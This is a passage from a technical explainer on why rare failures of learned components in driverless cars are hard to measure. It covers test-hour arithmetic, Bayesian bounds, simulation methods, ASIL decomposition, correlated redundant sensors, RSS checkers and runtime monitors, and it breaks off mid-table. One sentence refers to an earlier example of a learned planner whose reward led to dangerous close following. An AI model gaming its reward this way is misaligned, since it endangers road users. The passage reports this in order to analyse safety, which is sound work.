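The n hours in the rule of three have to come from the system whose failure rate the developer wants to know, and a software update changes that system. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year and get new software every month. Each version accumulates 250,000 hours. Even if nobody dies in that time, the developer can show only that the rate is below one death in 83,000 hours, which is 120 times the EU criterion.

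Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a developer cannot simply keep the earlier hours of testing after even a small repair, because the repair may introduce a new fault and there is no upper limit on how much damage that fault could do. To be confident that the software is even as reliable as before, the developer needs confidence that the repair added no fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to get this except by running the new version for a long time.

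Their argument is stronger for a retrained network. A programmer who edits one function can often show which other functions depend on it, whereas retraining can change every weight in a network and so its output for any image. The EU regulation requires the car to record which software version was running at each collision or emergency manoeuvre, so investigators can at least match each event to a version.

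JRC accepts one way to carry experience over to new software, which is to replay entire recorded trips with that software in simulation and estimate the collisions that would have occurred. The old hours can be reused only where the recording remains valid. For example, if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted.

### Two results from 1993

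The difficulty is much older than driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, set out the arithmetic for aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They called a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability", so the EU criterion sits at the edge of their range. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Somebody testing it would have to wait this long, on average, to see a single failure:

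| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They assumed that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, and noted that the problem is harder if that chance varies over time.

Reliability growth models can also require impractically long testing. These models use the fall in the failure rate as developers remove bugs to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as developers removed six bugs. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The best of the six programs would have needed 45,000 years.

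Carmakers have two advantages over the testers Butler and Finelli considered. The EU criterion is a thousand times looser than the rate in the aircraft example. Carmakers can also collect data from thousands of customers' cars, whereas Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies at once. Ten thousand cars driving day and night would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months, but the public would be exposed to the risk while it was being measured.

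Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t + t₀)

If all failure rates are treated as equally likely before testing, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Under the same assumption, after t₀ hours without failure, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀ per hour. This Bayesian result matches the frequentist 95% confidence bound.

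An observer who starts with a stronger belief in a system's reliability can claim more after testing, but the conclusion then comes mostly from that belief. For example, an observer who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing must essentially believe it before the test begins.

They also explain that debugging gives diminishing returns because frequent faults appear early and leave mostly rare ones behind. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Although one such fault hardly matters, thousands of them together could produce a failure every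 few years or months.

### Counting miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from RAND. Their benchmark was the American record for 2013, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to support three different claims with 95% confidence:

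| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also assumes that developers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

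Kalra and Paddock made two assumptions that shorten these distances. They treated the human rate as exactly known, although drivers fail to report many crashes and the American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. They also assumed that one unchanging system drove all the miles. However, they tested for a small improvement, which lengthens the distances, because a car that is 20% safer than human drivers is much harder to tell apart from them than one that is 80% safer.

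In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the report on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving, and that about a million miles would be enough. This works if crashes are fatal as often as they are with human drivers. But a driverless car might avoid most parking bumps and still fail to brake for wheelchair users, and seat belts do not protect people outside the car. It would then have fewer crashes, each more likely to be fatal.

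Larger fleets have weakened the report's practical conclusion more than its mathematics. When Kalra and Paddock wrote the report, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now driven enough to publish statistical comparisons with human crash rates. A fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, each driving ten hours a day at 25 miles per hour, would cover almost 275 million miles in a year and reach 30 million hours in less than three years.

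Such a fleet can put a useful upper bound on the total rate of harm, but showing that a single hazard is rare enough takes far longer. If the developer allows one hazard a hundredth of the EU criterion, showing that the car meets that limit takes 3 billion hours without a death from that hazard, which would take the 3,000 taxis more than 270 years.

The number of relevant encounters can be even smaller. The fleet of 10,000 cars in the earlier examples meets 73 million pedestrians a year, but only about 730 of them are crouching adults. If the cars detected all 730, the upper bound on their miss rate for crouching adults would be 0.4%. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such encounters, which the fleet would need about 41 years to have.

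Once somebody has identified the hazard, a developer can test for it much faster with a crouching dummy on a test track. At 12 runs an hour, 30,000 runs take 2,500 hours. The developer has to assume that the network responds to the dummy as it would to a person, and that the runs differ enough to count as separate tests. The second assumption is weak if every run uses the same dummy in the same coat.

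### Making rare events common in simulation

Scenario testing replaces hours of ordinary driving with relevant situations. JRC describes developers simulating every scenario they have derived, varying details such as speeds and distances, and including models of the system's weaknesses, such as extra sensor noise. It warns against simply adding up the remaining risks, because the remaining weaknesses mostly appear in rare conditions. Developers have to weight each result by how often the scenario occurs on the road.

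Importance sampling, which makes rare cases common in the simulation and corrects the averages afterwards, does this with a weight for each case:

weight = frequency on the road ÷ frequency in the simulation

Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, half of them with crouching adults, who make up 1 in 100,000 pedestrians on the road. Each encounter with a crouching adult gets a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002. If the car misses 200 crouching adults, they add 200 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000 to the overall miss rate, or four misses in 10 million encounters. To see 200 such misses by random sampling, the developer would need 500 million encounters.

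This approach requires far less testing, but the result depends on the assumed frequency. If crouching adults are really 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, their true contribution is ten times higher than calculated. JRC notes that accident and driving data seldom match a particular operational design domain closely, and that data on the most severe events are scarce. Even if the car misses nobody in the other 5,000 encounters, the upper bound on its miss rate for ordinary pedestrians is 6 in 10,000, far above the figure the developer calculated for crouching adults.

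Another kind of rare-event simulation, called splitting, works in stages. The developer runs many simulated drives, keeps those in which the car came within two metres of a person, and restarts them from that point with small random changes. Suppose 1 drive in 100 comes that close, 1 in 100 of the restarted drives comes within half a metre, and 1 in 100 of those ends in a collision. The collision rate is one per million drives, and the developer can estimate it with thousands of simulations instead of many millions. The method works only if the simulated drives can reach the real failure through these stages, so it will not find a blind spot for crouching adults if nobody in the simulation crouches.

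Both methods also depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces real conditions. If simulated fog is easier for the network than real fog, the estimated failure rate will be too low, even after a million simulated drives.

### Extending the curve from near misses

Extreme value methods estimate how often a car will collide from near misses in real driving, without simulated pedestrians. The developer records how close the car comes to a collision, for example as the shortest time left before an impact. Suppose this margin falls below 1 second once in 100 hours, below 0.8 seconds once in 1,000 hours and below 0.6 seconds once in 10,000 hours. Each 0.2-second drop makes the event ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the margin reaches zero, and the car collides, once in 10 million hours.

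A developer could obtain those three figures from perhaps 100,000 hours of driving, which makes the approach attractive. But the collision rate comes from extending the line well beyond the data. If the event became only five times rarer with each 0.2-second drop below 0.6 seconds, there would be a collision every 1.25 million hours, eight times as often as the extended line implies.

As in reinforcement learning, the curve also does not predict failures that have a separate cause. For example, a car that cannot detect crouching adults may have excellent margins as long as it doesn't encounter one.

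### Starting from a cautious belief

Conservative Bayesian inference lets a developer combine evidence from design and analysis with test hours, without specifying a complete prior belief. The developer states only how confident they are, based on the engineering evidence, that the failure rate is below some goal. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior belief consistent with that statement.

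Suppose the goal is one death in 100 million hours (ε = 10⁻⁸) and the limit is the EU's one in 10 million (p = 10⁻⁷). The developer's confidence that the car meets the goal is θ. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just does so, and a car that misses it has a rate just above the limit, where testing is least likely to expose it. After n hours without a death, the probability that the car is within the limit is at least

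θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The hours needed to raise this to 95% depend heavily on θ:

| Confidence before testing | Hours without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

A developer who is 50% confident before testing that the failure rate is low enough still needs as long a test as the rule of three requires. If the developer starts with 90% confidence, the test can be less than a third as long. Starting with 95% confidence means assuming what the test was meant to show.

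The argument therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. A company might point to its record with the same development process. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a process and sees it succeed in all n attempts should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes. Each would have to be an earlier car known to have met the goal of one death in 100 million hours, and showing that by testing would take 300 million hours per car. The earlier cars would also have to be similar enough to the new one for the record to apply, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software.

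The method is still useful because it requires the developer to write down a belief that would otherwise be described only with a phrase such as "engineering judgement", so an assessor can ask what supports it.

JRC also accepts dividing a failure into several weaknesses that have to occur together and testing each one separately. Multiplying their rates gives the rate of the failure only to the extent that the weaknesses are independent.

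### Numbers and arguments under ISO/PAS 8800

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project sets its own numerical requirements and supports them with an assurance argument. Suppose a requirement limits a detector to missing 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If the detector misses none of 30,000 randomly chosen pedestrians, it meets the requirement with 95% confidence. But those 30,000 could easily include no crouching adults. The argument therefore has to cover the assumptions behind the calculation: how the developer chose the pedestrians, who checked the labels, whether the test camera matches the one in the car, and whether anyone looked for groups of pedestrians on which the network does badly.

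In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, offer a template for such arguments about end-to-end learned driving. They say that safety arguments for this kind of driving are often inherently statistical and that testing cannot cover the whole domain. The template uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which developers record objections to a claim, called "defeaters", next to the evidence for it, and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, "The test contained no crouching adults" would be a defeater for the claim of 1 miss in 10,000.

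Including doubt in the argument is better than leaving it out, but the method does not quantify that doubt. Two assessors could read the same argument and disagree about whether the true miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Chen and colleagues themselves list measuring confidence among the method's unsolved problems.

JRC likewise recommends combining its statistical methods with qualitative arguments, because the statistics cover only part of the problem. ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level, but another part recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

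Butler and Finelli argue that software has a failure rate because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order and trigger the program's errors at some rate, even though the program itself is fixed. They accept that a program either matches its specification or does not, which leads some engineers to conclude that a failure rate for software has no meaning. Littlewood and Strigini add that it is unreasonable to exempt software if people treat every other risk in the system numerically.

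Their reasoning holds for learned components too, as long as the number comes with a description of the traffic. The more serious objection is that the required rates are often too low to measure. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of slides on perception, Lala (2021) starts from a human rate of 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours in the United States and assumes between 10 and 100 safety-critical decisions an hour. To match human drivers, perception could make a fatal error only once in about 18 million to 180 million decisions. Lala considers 1 miss in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 excellent for most machine-learning algorithms.

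The comparison exaggerates the gap because Lala assumes that every missed decision kills somebody and that the car has a single sensor. A car also usually gets many images of the same person before it has to brake. But to correct for these factors, the developer has to measure other rates too, such as how often a second sensor catches the miss. An assessor can treat a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 for a well-defined group of pedestrians as solid evidence, but should treat a claimed rate of 1 in 100 million as mostly a reflection of the assumptions behind it.

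### One incident in 10,000 hours

In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, Li Bo cited a limit of one incident in 10,000 hours for the new international standard. This limit is much easier to demonstrate, because it takes 30,000 hours without an incident, which a fleet of 10,000 cars would complete in less than four days.

It is also a thousand times looser than the EU criterion, if both count the same thing. They almost certainly do not. The article uses the German words for "failure rate" and "incident" and defines neither. Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers, converted to hours at 25 miles per hour, show how much depends on the definition:

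| Event | Human drivers in the United States |
|---|---|
| Death | One in 3.7 million hours |
| Reported injury | One in 52,000 hours |
| Reported crash | One in 21,000 hours |
| Any crash, including an estimate of unreported ones | One in 10,500 hours |

How strict Li's limit is depends on what counts as an incident. If only deaths count, the limit would allow several hundred times as many deaths as human drivers cause, which nobody could intend. If any crash counts, even a scraped bumper, the limit is close to ordinary human performance. If any error by the driving system counts, including those that a backup corrects before anybody notices, the limit could be quite strict.

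The definition of an incident matters to a developer because it can decide whether a detector passes. In the fleet of 10,000 cars, the detector that misses only crouching adults misses somebody about once every 4,000 hours. If every miss counts as an incident, its misses alone exceed the limit. If only deaths count, and one miss in ten is fatal, it causes about one incident every 40,000 hours and passes.

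Dividing the limit among AI subsystems and scenarios, as Li proposes, multiplies the testing needed. With five subsystems and 20 scenarios, equal shares would allow each of the 100 combinations one incident in a million hours, and the testing for each would rise from 30,000 hours to 3 million. Equal shares would make little sense, however, because they would allow a missed pedestrian as often as a needless stop in a car park.

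## Containing failures that cannot be ruled out

In an earlier example, a limit of one death in 10 million hours meant that a pedestrian detector could miss only 1 person in 24 million. A developer who can show that the detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 is short by a factor of 2,400, and more testing is unlikely to close that gap. The developer can instead accept that the detector will sometimes miss somebody, and design the rest of the car so that the miss hurts nobody. How well this works depends mostly on whether the other parts of the car fail in the same situations as the detector.

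### Splitting a requirement between two parts

ISO 26262 uses the term ASIL decomposition for splitting a requirement between two parts at lower ASILs. The first edition of Part 9, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), gives the permitted splits:

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |

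When engineers split a safety requirement between two parts, they keep the original level in brackets, so each half of an evenly split ASIL D requirement is ASIL B(D). Each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. If they are not, both keep the original ASIL, a rule that *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) repeats for automated driving. Two copies of the same software are generally not independent enough. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) keeps the clause on decomposition and adds an annex on finding failures with a common cause.

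For a driverless car, the requirement to brake for pedestrians in town is ASIL D. A developer might assign ASIL B(D) both to a camera with its neural network and to a radar. The radar must then be able to prevent the hazard without the camera. If it cannot pick out a person standing still, the split is invalid, however reliable the radar is.

ISO allows developers to assign only QM(D) to the network and ASIL D(D) to a conventional safety mechanism. It recommends giving the higher level to the safety mechanism, which is usually smaller and simpler. This arrangement suits the battery estimator described earlier, which has such a monitor. However, no equally simple device can tell whether somebody is in the road, and a conventional program that could do so at ASIL D would make the network unnecessary.

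Decomposition also leaves some requirements as strict as before. The limit on random hardware failures still applies to the safety goal as a whole, and any switch that selects between the two channels generally keeps the full ASIL, since its failure could defeat both.

The splits give no figure for how often two parts may fail together. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which the vehicle checks while running that redundant subsystems are independent. Such a check could compare hardware and software versions, but it is hard to see how it could show that two networks fail on different inputs.

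### What a second channel gains

If two channels each fail in 1 of 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 of 100 million cases. But if 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, these shared failures alone occur in 1 of a million cases, 100 times the rate for independent failures.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give a general formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability p:

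chance that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For rare failures it is roughly the share of one channel's failures that the other channel repeats. With p at 1 in 10,000:

| Correlation | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 100-fold |
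| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 | 1.7-fold |

If two networks both miss every crouching adult but detect everyone else, their misses have a correlation of 1, and the second network detects no one that the first one misses.

The channels' failures can be correlated even if the channels have no defect in common, because some people are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 1,000 wears dark clothes on an unlit road in rain, and that each channel misses a tenth of these people and nobody else. Each channel then misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 overall. If the two channels' misses are independent within this group, both will miss a hundredth of the group, or 1 pedestrian in 100,000, which is a thousand times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all pedestrians.

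### Mobileye's independence assumption

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems, uses this kind of redundancy. One of its perception subsystems uses only cameras, and another uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In its published safety methodology, the company states that the chance of both subsystems missing a critical object is the product of their individual chances of missing it. It can therefore validate each subsystem against a much less demanding target.

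*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out Mobileye's safety model, uses a looser assumption called one-sided c-approximate independence:

chance that both fail ≤ c × chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails

The purpose is to avoid the billion hours of driving that a direct test would take. If c is 1, the formula gives the simple product. c is about 100 in the example where 1% of failures have a common cause, and 1,000 in the dark clothes example. Engineers cannot measure c just once, because it changes with the channels' failure rates. If both channels improve to 1 failure in 100,000, and 1% of those failures still have a common cause, c rises from about 100 to about 1,000.

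The physical argument for Mobileye's design is sound within limits, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts that the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well for isolated conditions like this. The assumption can break down when a software fault freezes or delays data before the car combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. The symptoms of bad weather and a faulty sensor together may look like ordinary clutter, and a diagnostic that looks for single faults may miss them.

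The more basic objection to any argument of this form is that someone has to prove the channels are independent. If they are, a developer can support the figure of 1 in 100 million by testing each channel on about 37,000 cases. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly, which here means roughly 300 million cases.

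A simpler check has the same problem. Suppose the camera misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and the radar detects all of 300 pedestrians whom the camera missed. By the rule of three, the radar then misses at most about 1% of the pedestrians the camera misses, so both sensors miss the same pedestrian no more than about once in a million. But it takes about 3 million pedestrians to produce 300 camera misses, and by the same rule, 3 million pedestrians without a joint miss would establish that limit directly.

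### How often different networks fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between two networks' errors. They trained pairs of small networks to classify images of handwritten letters, or of animals and machines, and repeated each experiment ten times. When both networks had the same training data and design, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for the other images. With separate data, different designs and different methods of setting the initial weights, it was still 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all of the reduction came from separating the data. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse.

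They then sorted the images by how confident the networks were. For networks with separate data and designs, the correlation was around 0.25 among the images with the least confident answers and close to 1 among those with the most confident answers. Some of the images in the most confident group may have wrong labels. Where the labels are right, the result weakens the case for redundancy, since a car that checks its networks' confidence will not catch errors that both networks make confidently.

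Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. A single detector got 19.4% of objects wrong, counting both misses and false detections. Five detectors with different designs were all wrong on 4.4% of objects. When one detector instead processed images from five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, all five results were wrong for 9.7% of objects.

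Different sensors provide better redundancy than different networks running on the same image. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 2.9% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time.

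The next table compares the measured rates of joint failure with the rates that independence would give, calculated from the published results:

| Pair | Both wrong | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two letter classifiers with separate data and designs | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Two detectors from the same family (YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n) | 14.5% | At most 3.6% |
| Two detectors of different design (YOLOv8n and FCOS) | 7.8% | At most 3.0% |
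| Camera and lidar detectors, objects within 10 m | 5.2% | 2.9% |

The camera and lidar results correspond to a correlation of about 0.16. If that figure also held for channels that each miss 1 person in 10,000, both channels would miss the same person in about 1 in 62,000 cases, a sixfold improvement over a single channel.

The measured correlation between misses may not hold in a driverless car, because these are research detectors with error rates far above what such a car could accept. Some of the labelled objects may also have been hard for both sensors to see, which would raise the correlation. The rarer misses of a better detector might have more varied causes and coincide less often, or they might mostly be hard cases that defeat every sensor. Still, none of the measurements comes close to supporting a 10,000-fold improvement, so a developer who claims one needs evidence from the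 two channels the vehicle actually uses.

Gottschalk and colleagues point out that if a single network processes the data from all the sensors together, the developer can only test it as one system. Such a system draws on several sensors but has no second channel whose result could correct the first.

### Limiting a learned component with a simple checker

A checker is a conventional program that blocks unsafe outputs from a learned component. Because it is small and has a written specification, engineers can apply the usual methods of ISO 26262 to it. Mobileye limits its system's driving decisions with a checker based on a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

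Under RSS, the gap to a vehicle ahead is safe if the car would avoid a collision in a defined worst case, where the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind keeps accelerating for its whole response time and then brakes only moderately. Suppose both are travelling at 72 km/h, the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second before braking at 4 m/s². The vehicle ahead stops in 25 metres and the car behind in about 65, so the safe gap is about 40 metres. If a learned planner proposes to follow at 25 metres, the checker can reject that plan, whatever reward the planner was trained to maximise. This would have prevented the dangerous close following in the earlier reinforcement learning example.

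Mobileye says that a car obeying the rules will never cause an accident. That guarantee covers the car's driving decisions, and it depends on assumptions about how others drive and on the car perceiving the road correctly. If the perception system misses a crouching adult, the checker calculates safe distances as if the road were empty and approves the planner's decision to drive on.

Checking the perception itself is harder. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the main system can detect only some of its errors. The proposed monitor focuses on errors in position and speed. A position error of about 1 metre can make a vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane, or a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement. Detecting a person the main system has missed requires another sensor, which again raises the question of whether both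 sensors miss the same people.

### Monitoring for silent failures

A silent failure is a confident wrong output that produces no error message. According to Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitors for ordinary software miss these failures because their rules detect events such as program crashes or transient hardware errors, while a network that mistakes a person for road is running normally.

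Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose a monitor that checks a network's outputs against a precise rule about how they should behave over time. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They converted it automatically into a small program that used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector it monitored.

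The monitor was tested in a simulator on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones that included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenarios, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In one of the failures it caught, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor reacted because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who could not have vanished from the road.

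With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. A greater weakness is that Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor enforces. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor enforces its rule well, but not that the rule covers most dangerous errors. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor would also miss a crouching adult whom the detector never classifies as a pedestrian.

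Yang and Wang present these two misses as a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule that forbids the network from classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. But only the simulator provides the true label for each pedestrian, so on the road the monitor would need another source of that information.

This also weakens their suggestion that a monitor at ASIL B could support a network with an ASIL D function. Under the permitted splits, the network would need ASIL B too, and each would have to satisfy the original requirement by itself, which a monitor that depends on the network's own labels cannot do.

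### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) argue in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* that the analysis in ISO 21448 should lead to a requirement for such a monitor, because driving in surroundings too different from the training data is a major hazard. They compared three methods on four image classifiers. The simplest treats an image as unfamiliar if the network gives its best answer a low probability. The other two adjust the image or the network's output to make unfamiliar images stand out more.

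All four networks had learned to classify small images of animals and machines. The researchers then mixed in unfamiliar images and set each monitor to catch 95% of them. The table gives the share of familiar images that the monitors wrongly rejected at that setting:

| Unfamiliar images | Familiar images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| Photographs of other objects | 46% to 72% |
| House numbers | 10% to 67% |
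| Random noise, three of the networks | 0.5% to 27% |
| Random noise, the fourth network | 98% to nearly 100% |

The fourth network was evidently more confident about random noise than about the images it had trained on, which is surprising because noise looks nothing like a photograph to a person.

Even the better results would be hard to use in a car. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 10% of familiar ones, and 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 images, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch about one unfamiliar image. The developer can raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but then the monitor catches fewer unfamiliar images or reacts later.

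These were tiny images from general collections, and the methods date from before 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current monitor would perform on road scenes.

This approach is also limited because the network can be right about an unfamiliar input, as with the road worker whom the SMIRK emergency brake detected and then discarded. It can also be wrong about an input that looks familiar. A crouching adult fills a small part of an image that otherwise shows an ordinary street, so a monitor that judges the whole image may not detect anything unusual. Mohseni and colleagues therefore treat errors on familiar inputs as a separate problem, for which a developer can train a second network to predict when the first will be wrong. A developer can also estimate the network's uncertainty by running it many times with small random changes. One version for a steering network needed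 128 runs for each estimate, which is slow for a car that has to react immediately.

Several of these monitors are also learned components. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 covers both AI that performs a function and AI that acts as a safety mechanism. A developer who adds a learned monitor therefore has to derive safety requirements for it and argue that it meets them.

### Why a false alarm is a hazard

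If a car brakes hard whenever a monitor raises an alarm, every false alarm endangers the people in the vehicles behind. That is why needless hard braking on a motorway was rated ASIL D in the earlier example.

Suppose a monitor prevents 20 serious collisions with pedestrians a year in a fleet of 10,000 cars that together drive 3 million hours a year, and that 1 needless emergency stop in 1,000 causes a serious collision from behind. If the monitor triggers 20,000 needless stops a year, or one every 150 hours of driving, it would cause as many serious collisions as it prevents. Even at a lower rate, it would move some of the risk from pedestrians to the people in following cars.

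Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but that does not show that it meets this standard. They calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% of scenarios, or about two false alarms an hour if each scenario lasted a minute.

The same conflict arises when engineers combine redundant channels. A car that brakes whenever either channel detects a person also reacts to the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it reacts to far fewer false alarms, but a miss by either channel prevents it from braking. If each channel misses 1 person in 10,000, the car can then miss up to 2 in 10,000, twice as many as with one channel.

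A majority vote among three channels limits both missed detections and false alarms. If the channels fail independently, at least two miss the same person in only 3 of 100 million cases, and a false alarm requires two channels to make the same mistake. Correlated failures make both errors more likely than this calculation suggests. Nagao and Machida tested systems built by adding detectors one at a time, up to five. The highest average precision was 0.61, from four detectors with a consensus vote, compared with 0.52 for one detector and 0.41 when all five had to agree.

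A milder response makes false alarms less dangerous. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping, switching to a backup, and continuing with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. Once a car has slowed gently from 50 to 30 km/h, it can stop with firm braking in about 4 metres instead of 12. Slowing down gives most of the benefit if somebody is in the road and causes little trouble if nobody is. This only works if the alarm comes early, because a car travelling at 50 km/h with a person 12 metres ahead has to brake fully or not at all.

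### When stopping is not safe

Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle reaches a safe state when it detects a fault and switches the function off. This is often true of driver assistance, because the driver can carry on without it. But if a driverless car switches off its steering at 100 km/h, no one can take over. It has to keep some ability to drive until it has stopped in a suitable place. A car stopped in a motorway lane, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that is still moving.

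The rules on decomposition address part of this problem. If switching a part off cannot prevent the hazard, ISO requires developers to show that the independent parts have adequate availability, meaning they will work when needed.

Suppose the main driving channel fails at random once in 10,000 hours, and an equally reliable backup takes over. If the car needs one minute to reach a safe place, the chance that the backup also fails in that minute is 1 in 600,000, so the car loses both channels about once in 6 billion hours. If it instead uses the backup to finish an hour-long trip, it loses both once in 100 million hours, so it should stop soon. But if heavy spray causes the main channel's failures and also disables the backup in 1 of every 100 of them, the car loses both once in a million hours, however quickly it tries to stop.

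The type of stop also determines what the backup must be able to do. A car needs little more than working brakes to stop in its lane, but it may be hit from behind. To pull over, it must also detect whether a cyclist is beside it and whether the hard shoulder is free. If a perception fault triggered the stop, the car may not be able to check either reliably. In the robotaxi crash described earlier, the pull-over manoeuvre dragged the pedestrian along the road.

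Because every car in a fleet runs the same monitor, a false alarm can also affect many of them at once. If the monitor treats the decorations at a street festival as unfamiliar, each arriving car may stop there, and together they could block an ambulance. The developer can limit this by letting the cars continue slowly, or by having a person assess the scene remotely, provided the connection works and the person answers in time.

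A fallback starts only after something detects a problem. If the camera, the radar and the monitor all fail to react to a crouching adult, nothing triggers braking, even if the backup could have stopped the car safely.

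## How regulators have treated rare failures on the road

A developer can follow every ISO standard and still lose permission to drive. Governments decide that under vehicle law, which shares the standards' idea of unreasonable risk but does not use their ratings. Four sets of rules matter most for driverless cars:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main test | Who checks before release |
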